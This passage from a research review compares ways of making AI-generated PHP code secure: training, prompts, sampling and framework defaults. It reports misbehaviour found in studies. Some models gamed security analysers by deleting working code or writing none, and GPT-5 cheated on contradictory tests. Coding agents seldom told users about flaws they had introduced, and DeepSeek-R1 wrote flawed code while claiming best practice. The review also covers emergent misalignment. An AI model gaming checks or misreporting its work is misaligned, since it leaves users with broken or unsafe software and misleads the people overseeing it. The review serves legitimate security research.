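Five of the 66 techniques train a model to write secure code. Three of them, SVEN, SafeCoder and PurpCode, appeared in the previous section. Of the other two, SecCoderX takes its rewards from a second model trained to recognise vulnerabilities, and REAL combines rewards from program analysis and tests.

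Kadam measured security in two ways. In CWEval, a set of 119 tasks, a program counts only if it passes both functional and security tests. In CyberSecEval, a detector with fixed rules flags insecure code, whether or not the program works.

| Gemma 4 31B | Calls per task | Secure and correct | Flagged as insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 1 | 47.9% | 32.6% |
| SafeCoder | 1.07 | 50.2% | 23.6% |
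| REAL | 1 | 54.4% | 26.4% |
| SVEN | 1 | 55.0% | 24.9% |
| *PurpCode* | 1 | 56.5% | 20.4% |
| SecCoderX | 1 | 57.0% | 22.0% |
| Untrained, best of two | 2 | 55.4% | 27.3% |
| Untrained, best of about four | 4.19 | 57.1% | 26.6% |

The margin of error for the secure-and-correct rate is between five and seven points. SecCoderX, PurpCode and REAL beat the untrained model's single answer by more than that margin, SVEN by almost exactly the margin, and SafeCoder by less. None of the five differs clearly from best-of-n. Training therefore achieved with one call roughly what sampling achieved with two to four, so anyone who runs a model millions of times could make far fewer calls.

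These gains are still far smaller than the rise in secure code from 59% to 92% that SVEN's developers reported. However, they used CodeQL to check only whether the code was secure, and their model was much weaker than Gemma 4. Gemma 4 may also have already learned most of what SVEN's 803 pairs of programs teach.

Some of the trained models became worse at older programming problems. On two standard sets, SVEN's solve rate was 8.8 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and SafeCoder's was 7 points lower. But none of the five trained models did worse on contest problems published after July 2026. The older problems were probably in Gemma's original training data, so the security training may have reduced its recall of them more than its ability to program.

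Kadam also trained two Gemma models with new versions of the standard methods. One version used reinforcement learning to reward programs that passed their tests and drew no warnings. With one answer per task, it raised the secure-and-correct rate of Gemma 4 31B from 49.5% to 63.2%. But it left Gemma 4 26B at 47%, so a developer can't assume that a method will carry over even to a closely related model.

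The review's only author, Kadam, works for the company that paid for it. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted their data. When a colleague of Kadam's repeated a sample of the decisions on full texts, the two sets of decisions matched 80% of the time. Kadam also failed to obtain 687 of the 1,777 reports selected for full reading.

Those weaknesses affect the survey of the literature more than the experiments. The main limit of the comparison of techniques is that it used a single medium-sized model. Kadam also had to rebuild some techniques from their descriptions. Of the 52 that could be checked against a published number, 48 came within 5% of it.

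### Fewer warnings without safer programs

Of the 29 security techniques, trained or not, 23 produced fewer CyberSecEval warnings than best-of-n, but only six had a higher secure-and-correct rate. Part of that contrast may be noise, since the two measures use different tasks and the second has a wider margin of error. The gap is clearer in another of Kadam's experiments, where the model received the analysers' warnings about its program and revised the code, using up to four calls.

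| | Programs with a security warning | Secure and correct, CWEval | Secure and correct, *BaxBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, one answer | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, revising after warnings | 15.4% | 56.3% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 42.7% | 74.9% | 58.5% |

Gemma with an analyser is far safer than Claude Opus 5.5 without one when judged by warnings, but Claude Opus 5.5 is well ahead when judged by tests and attacks on working programs. Veracode's claim that a middling model with a scanner does better than the best model alone rests on the first kind of result.

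A warning can disappear because the code has become safe, because the flaw has taken a form the analyser doesn't recognise, or because the risky code is gone. Here is an invented case of the last:

```php
// Before: works, but is open to SQL injection
function findOrders($db, $city) {
    return $db->query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = '$city'")->fetchAll();
}

// After: no warnings
function findOrders($db, $city) {
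    return [];
}
```

The second function contains no SQL, so it can't have a SQL injection flaw, but it also no longer finds any orders. Auto-escaping doesn't risk breaking the feature this way, because the page still shows the visitor's comment.

In one example from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) asked DeepSeek-Coder for a function that creates a number of text files in a given directory and writes a random digit in each. The program worked but accepted any directory name, so an attacker could have made it write outside the intended folder. They then applied CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model's choice of tokens as it writes. The new program kept little more than the import lines and the function's header, so it would pass any security scan but created no files.

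Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec, which rewrites the request until an analyser stops reporting flaws. They checked each output for both security and function, using two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each, with three analysers and two language models as judges. The techniques often improved security by deleting vulnerable lines or writing code unrelated to the task. Many lowered the original model's combined score by more than half.

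That is a much worse result than Kadam's, in which SVEN and SafeCoder both scored somewhat above the untrained model. The base models may explain part of the difference, since Dai and colleagues included older ones such as CodeLlama, which are less capable to begin with. Unlike Kadam, they also gave partial credit to programs that passed only some tests. But Kadam reports that SecCoderX's developers also found that earlier methods often reduced the rate of secure, working code, by 14% to 54%.

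Analysers also miss flaws in code that does work. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL, the analyser used to evaluate SVEN and SafeCoder, can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In one example, it reported no flaws in a program that ran any shell script the user supplied. Kadam cites a comparison in which the analyser Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17%.

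The problem is worse if the analyser also supplies the reward. Kadam reports that models trained in *PurpCode* learned to write no code at all, and that adding a reward for passing functional tests doesn't fully solve the problem. Kadam also describes a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, where GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks.

### Feature requests in real projects

All these tasks are small compared with adding a feature to an existing application. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a harder benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 feature requests in 100 real projects. The average task involves about 175 lines of edits, and the coding agent gets no security guidance. In one task, the agent has to give GitPython, a Python library, a method for copying repositories. Functional tests check that copying works, and security tests check that the method is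 safe, which here requires it to look for unsafe options before running the copy command.

In the original test, the best agent at writing working code, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions for 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% were also secure. Kadam's October results for newer models are much better:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
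| Claude 4 Sonnet, original test | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.4% | 42.2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 47.7% | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2% | 50.1% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 60% |

Even Claude Opus 5.5 leaves a flaw in two of every five working solutions. The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. Kadam cites a newer benchmark, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, on which the best of six leading agents wrote code that was both secure and working for only 25.1% of tasks.

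It is unclear how many of these flaws are SQL injection or XSS. SusVibes covers 79 kinds of weakness, with an average of fewer than three tasks each, so even a full breakdown would provide little evidence about either flaw. Trained models' scores on CWEval have the same problem. A model could use parameterized queries every time and still do badly on both benchmarks because of unsafe file paths or missing permission checks. The repeated attacks on the recipe site and recommendation service are still the better evidence on injection alone. In those tests, models nearly always protected the database but usually left the page open to XSS.

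The newer scores don't isolate the effect of security training either, because these models are better at programming in general. Across 13 models, Kadam found that those that solved more new contest problems also wrote safer code, with a correlation of 0.95 for CWEval. Part of that correlation is built in, because CWEval only counts programs that work. But the number of security warnings per line of code was just as closely correlated with programming ability. Veracode compared groups of models by size and found little difference in security, but size is a poor proxy for ability.

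The difference between models was larger than the gain from any technique in the training comparison. On CWEval, the best trained version of Gemma scored nine points higher than the untrained Gemma, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25 points higher.

Training can also target agents directly. Kadam describes SecureVibe, which trains an agent to plan for security and test its own work. Its developers report that secure and working solutions rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 6.9 on BaxBench, and that the agent also became slightly better at ordinary programming tasks. If these gains hold up, they are larger on realistic work than the small-task results would suggest. But they are the developers' own figures, so they need the same independent check as the others.

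### Instructions instead of training

Telling a model to write secure code, which takes less work than training it, barely helped on SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents hints about which weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose by about three percentage points, while the share of working solutions fell by as much as seven.

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) told leading models to write secure production code for small Python tasks and named the weaknesses that the test would check. The models still wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time, and in roughly 13% of cases the vulnerable program also passed its functional tests. Ordinary requests would probably have produced fewer flaws, because the researchers had searched for harmless-sounding requests that tend to lead to vulnerable code.

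They then improved the standing instructions automatically. A language model reworded the difficult requests many times to produce a large, varied set. The models answered these requests, the analyser Semgrep flagged the flaws, and GPT-5.4 used its reports to rewrite the instructions. The procedure kept the versions that led to fewer warnings. On new requests, the final instructions reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48%, with little change in how many programs passed their tests.

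Optimising the instructions for one model costs about $150 and works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. The instructions also helped with 203 requests from real coding sessions that were not used in the optimisation. But Semgrep both guided the rewriting and graded the result, so some of the gain may consist of avoiding patterns that Semgrep recognises.

Kadam's comparison provides a partial check. On Gemma 4 31B, *SecureForge* raised the secure-and-correct rate from 47.9% to 52.9%, a gain at the margin of error. It used nearly two calls per task, and keeping the better of two answers gave 55.4%.

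Constitutional Spec-Driven Development, another set of written instructions, did better. It gives the model a list of security principles, each linked to known weaknesses, and asks it to follow them. With one call per task it reached 57.1%, the same as SecCoderX, the best of the trained methods. At least for this model, including good rules in the request worked as well as retraining. As with SVEN's prefix, though, someone has to supply the rules each time.

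Short instructions have less predictable effects. In Kadam's main experiment, a brief instruction naming the quality to aim for raised Gemma 4 31B's secure-and-correct rate from 49.5% to 60.9% but lowered Claude Opus 5.5's from 74.9% to 66.0%. Both changes exceed the margin of error.

Security instructions can also make generated code less secure. In the conference poster *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of requests in nine languages, including PHP. One request in each pair was vague, left out details or asked for something risky, such as switching off certificate checks. The other added security guidance. The guidance lowered a model's vulnerability rate by up to 45%. But where security conflicted with what the user wanted, up to 19% of the pairs went from a secure answer to a vulnerable one.

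Random variation between answers could have produced most or all of the cases that Ma and colleagues call regressions. In the conflict cases, 52% of answers were vulnerable without guidance, and the net gain fell as low as 12 points, which would leave 40% vulnerable. If the two answers in each pair were otherwise unrelated, 48% × 40%, or about 19%, of pairs would go from secure to vulnerable by chance. The result does show that guidance helps less when the request is unsafe. To show that guidance causes new flaws, the researchers would also need to compare pairs of answers to the same unchanged request.

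### Side effects outside programming

Training a model on code can change its behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code with undisclosed flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave people. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Researchers at OpenAI later reversed the misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples. These results are good evidence that secure code doesn't cause the problem, but they don't establish that training an ordinary model on secure code improves its behaviour in general. Badly designed rewards may carry a similar risk, since Kadam cites a finding that models that learned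 to cheat on programming tasks later misbehaved more broadly.

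## A trained tendency compared with an enforced rule

Training, better instructions and repeated sampling all make unsafe code rarer, but a large application gives a model hundreds of chances to write it. If each of N queries is unsafe with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that the application has at least one flaw is:

```text
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

For an application with 200 queries, this gives:

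| Chance that a query is unsafe | Expected flaws | Chance of at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% |

To bring the chance of a flaw down to 5%, the model would have to get no more than about one query in 3,900 wrong. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly 12,000 queries in a row without a flaw.

The measured rates for SQL injection are probably nearer the top of the table. In the two tasks where von Arx and colleagues attacked the same programs in both ways, about 4% of working programs were open to SQL injection. If we guess that each program contained five queries, the rate per query was about 0.8%. Many of the models tested are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

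### When errors cluster

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a model that joins strings in one file is more likely to do it again in the same project. Suppose it makes no errors in 95% of projects but gets one query in five wrong in the other 5%, perhaps because those projects are old and full of joined strings. The average error rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of applications have a flaw, and each of those has about 40. Clustering therefore makes the formula overstate the chance that a typical application has a flaw, and it makes an average test score a poor guide to the error rate in an old application.

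The same error can also appear in many applications. If thousands of developers ask the same model for the same search page, an attack that works on one result may work on many. Using a different model for the review helps less than it would if models failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write the same program, a missile-defence calculation from a 1986 experiment, using many combinations of model and programming language. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

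Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These were ordinary bugs, and security flaws may be shared between programs more or less often.

### What a reviewer has to read

Suppose the same 200 queries go through a library that enforces parameters, and six of them use its escape hatch. A reviewer only has to read those six. Even without a review, a 1% error rate per query gives a 6% chance of at least one flaw in the six, compared with 87% in all 200.

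The other 194 queries can fail only if the library or the rule has a bug, which does happen. Positive Technologies' *PT experts have improved the security of the PHP language* describes flaws in a PHP extension and a database driver that could allow SQL injection in any program using them. PHP's developers fixed both, and the programs did not have to change.

Without an enforced rule, any of the 200 queries could be unsafe, so a reviewer has to read them all. Better training makes this harder in one respect, because a reviewer who rarely finds a bad query might well stop looking carefully. At an error rate of 0.1%, there would be only one in every five applications of this size.

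Most PHP frameworks fall between these cases, because they use parameters by default but still let anyone call their raw query methods. A team can get closer to an enforced rule by making its build fail whenever PHPStan or Psalm reports a query built by joining strings, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Copying from the surrounding code

Blade escapes `{{ $comment }}` regardless of how many raw `echo` statements the rest of the project contains, whereas a model's output depends on its context, which may include those statements.

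*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this with recent agents. In the first experiment, an agent wrote a small web service in a folder that held up to five finished ones, none of which the new service depended on. In one version of the project, the finished services had kinds of flaws that the new service could also have, and in another the researchers had repaired those flaws. They used 96 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, but none in PHP.

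Vulnerable neighbours lowered the secure-and-correct rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with a project that had no neighbours, and repaired neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new service made little consistent difference. XSS was among the three kinds of flaw that spread most, but SQL injection was not. This fits the earlier tests, in which models used parameterised queries much more reliably than they escaped output.

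The effect was far larger in the second experiment, where agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. A mistake in that code could let input corrupt the program's memory. The researchers prepared two copies of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere had the necessary safety check. 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's code was safe when the similar code had the check, compared with 42% when it didn't. The average gap across five agents was 35 percentage points.

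Sun and colleagues suggest that the experiments differed because the C and C++ tasks required agents to read the surrounding code. Adding a page to an old PHP site is more like those tasks, since an agent has to find out how the site connects to its database and prints its pages. But a query built by joining strings is easier to recognise than a missing memory check, so the gap in PHP could well be smaller.

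The agents usually knew enough to avoid these mistakes. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in about 77% of cases. But the agents' closing messages rarely warned the user about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 12% of cases, and three of the five agents never did.

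Instructions changed how much the agents copied from surrounding code. Telling them to follow the project's style, a natural request in a shared codebase, increased both the harm from bad examples and the benefit from good ones. For GLM 5.3, the loss from vulnerable surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the harm for most of them, but also reduced the benefit of good examples. A general reminder about security helped too, though agents still did worse when the surrounding code was vulnerable.

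An earlier study, *SoK* (2025), found no such effect. Models shown the patched versions of 200 vulnerable functions reproduced flaws just as often as models shown the vulnerable versions. The two results may not conflict, because a single function is a much weaker influence than a whole project. In Sun and colleagues' first experiment, the effect was stronger with five neighbours than with one.

### Political words and DeepSeek-R1

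Even words that have nothing to do with the code can change how often a model writes vulnerable code. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, 50 programming tasks in 121 variants. Each variant added a phrase about who the code was for or where they were based. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), without such phrases, 19% of answers were vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

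One example was a PHP program for handling PayPal payments. The answer was secure when the prompt didn't include the extra phrase, which said that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet. When the phrase was added, the program had hard-coded passwords or keys, read user input insecurely and wasn't valid PHP. The accompanying text still described it as following PayPal's best practices.

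The Tibet figure is uncertain. Each variant had 250 answers, which gives a margin of error of at least five points, and a few of the 121 variants will differ from the baseline by chance. A language model graded the answers, and in a sample of 85, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. But CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and this pattern is better evidence than any single percentage.

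CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese political rules gave those words negative associations, which affected the code. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. The model is now old, and the result covers security flaws in general, without a separate rate for injection. Still, a developer who measures a model's error rate on neutral requests can't be sure that the rate applies to a request that mentions a particular customer. A database treats a parameter as data regardless of who the customer is.

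### What an upgrade reaches

Upgrading an application to React 19 gives every link in it the new protection against `javascript:` addresses, including links written years earlier. But retraining a model doesn't repair a flawed comment page that the model wrote in 2024.

For new code, a retrained model can reach users faster than a PHP upgrade. A company that hosts a model can switch its users to a new version at once, although some customers stay on an older version and people who run open models keep the one they downloaded. PHP's maintainers can't update other people's servers. In late 2025, HackerTarget estimated that about 41% of all websites ran PHP versions that the maintainers no longer patched for security. Since PHP runs roughly 70% of websites, that would be nearly 60% of PHP sites. Some Linux distributions patch old versions themselves, so the share without patches is presumably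 lower.

Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* gives some reasons why sites stay on these unsupported ("end-of-life") versions. Owners fear that an update will break the site, and PHP's upgrade path is designed for moving from one version to the next, so upgrading gets harder the longer they wait. A framework-side fix can reach old programs, which retraining can't do, but many of the oldest programs never receive it.

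### The PHP patches of October 2026

Relying on one shared component also has a drawback. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Parameters and escaped templates do not protect against such an attacker.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that somebody had published a working exploit and that security agencies told operators to install the fix or take their systems offline. InfoQ adds that operators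 spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the new version.

The fixes covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5. If older versions had the same flaws, their users would have had to rush an upgrade they had been putting off before they could apply the fixes. A month after these fixes, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap left by the PHP2Shell fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

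This is a good argument against putting all the protection in one place, but it doesn't favour training. A site that runs PHP depends on PHP whether a person or a model wrote its code. A widely used model is also a shared component, and its mistakes are harder to undo. After PHP2Shell, each operator could install a single known fix. If a popular model had been writing the same XSS flaw for a year, its developer could correct the model, but somebody would still have to find and repair every affected page.

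### What a model can do that an upgrade cannot

Each framework's developers have to choose its defaults separately, which is why Django and Laravel escape output by default and WordPress still doesn't. A single model writes code for all three. If training taught it to call `esc_html` in WordPress and use templates in Django, developers on both would benefit without either project having to agree on a new default. SafeCoder's uneven results across languages show that secure habits don't automatically transfer from one language to another, but the model's developer can add training examples for each language.

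A model-side fix also breaks no existing programs, so nobody has to rewrite templates when a model learns to escape output. Concern about breaking existing code held back several of PHP's proposed protections.

Models can also repair old code, which may prove to be their largest contribution. For their experiments, Sun and colleagues needed secure and vulnerable versions of many small services. They wrote one reference fix by hand for each kind of flaw in each framework, then had Claude Opus 4.8 adapt it to the other services. They checked every change themselves and ran functional and security tests.

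A company could convert an old PHP site in much the same way, with a programmer converting one joined query and an agent converting the rest. The services in the study were small and had thorough tests, while an old PHP site may have none. But migration has always been the laborious part of framework-side fixes, and the Google team that converted its browser code needed about a year. If agents make such conversions much less work, the main objection to stricter frameworks is much weaker.

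### When the old function stops working

The two kinds of fix can also reinforce each other during training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for PHP code that passes its functional tests, and runs those tests on a current version of PHP:

| What the model writes | Result of the test | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A call to `mysql_query` | Fatal error | Less probable |
| `mysqli_query` with a joined string | Pass | More probable |
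| A query with parameters | Pass | More probable |

Because PHP 7 removed `mysql_query`, training a model to write code that passes tests should steer it away from that function, even if nobody mentions security. The same tests do nothing to discourage building SQL queries by joining strings. This is an inference from how rewards work, and the closest studies each test only part of it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested what models do without such a push. They took real Python functions that called either a deprecated function or its replacement, cut each one off just before the call, and had seven models complete it. When the original code had used the deprecated function, 70% to 90% of the completions that called either function called the deprecated one. When the original had used the replacement, 9% to 18% did. The models date from 2024 or earlier,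 but the result matches what Sun and colleagues later found with vulnerable code.

The models were especially likely to use a deprecated function when its replacement looked almost the same. In PyTorch, a machine learning library, several functions had only moved to a new location in the library, and models chose the deprecated version about 50% to 70% of the time. The change from `mysql_query` to `mysqli_query` is similarly small.

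Deprecation alone probably doesn't push a model away from a function, because deprecated functions still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same programs twice, once counting deprecated functions as correct and once not. One customised model's pass rate was 74% under the lenient rule and 45% under the strict one. Training with ordinary tests would have rewarded the full 74%, including programs that used deprecated functions.

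An error from a failing function changes what a model writes, at least within a single task. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) gave models 328 Python problems that each required a particular version of a library, and ran the answers on that version. The leading models of the time solved about half. After seeing the error from a sample test, most models solved roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more. The models were not retrained, so this shows that they can use the error to fix their code, but not that training on it produces a lasting habit.

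*ReCode* (2025) comes closest to testing the training itself. It used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 examples to teach models to update code for a new library version, and reports significant improvement. However, it rewarded answers for resembling the correct text, not for running, and the models were given the new documentation to work from.

If the inference is right, stricter frameworks would improve models as well as programs. If PHP had adopted `is_literal` and database libraries used it to reject joined queries, the second row of the table would also end in an error. An ordinary functional test would then penalise SQL injection without a security analyser. This training would also weaken as unsafe queries became rare, but the library would still reject the ones that remained.

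### Choosing a framework and explaining it

The applications that Tenzai attacked showed that the choice of framework can matter more than a model's skill at escaping, and the model often makes that choice for a new application. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models prefer established libraries. When starting new projects, open models repeatedly chose the same few, while commercial models varied more. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) treats a model's skill with a library as another factor for developers to consider, and compares 170 libraries on that basis.

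For now, models' preference for popular tools is mostly good for security, because React, Django and Laravel all escape by default, though WordPress, which is also popular, does not. The preference also puts newer, safer tools at a disadvantage. If PHP adopts its proposed markup expressions, which would escape values by default, models will have been trained on decades of code that uses `<?=` and almost no examples of the new syntax.

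Framework developers can give coding agents information that the training data lacks. Laravel Boost, a package from Laravel's developers, provides guidelines and searchable documentation that match the versions a project has installed. An agent can then look up the current way to write a query or a template instead of relying on what it learned from old tutorials.

The closest measurement of such help comes from Python. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 older models to use 270 functions that library developers had changed or added after the models' training. The models at least tried to follow the change in 75% of answers when given only a short description of it, and in 93% when given the full documentation. Among those attempts, the share that ran rose from 43% to 66%, and having models reason first and then check their own code added another 11 points.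 The study didn't test security, and current models would probably do much better on all these measures.

Documentation still only makes the safe form more likely. The project's existing code also influences what an agent writes, and guidance to match the existing style could make the agent's output less safe on a site full of raw `echo` statements. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing flaws before giving agents new work. On an old PHP site, that would mean moving the existing pages into templates so that the code an agent copies is already safe.
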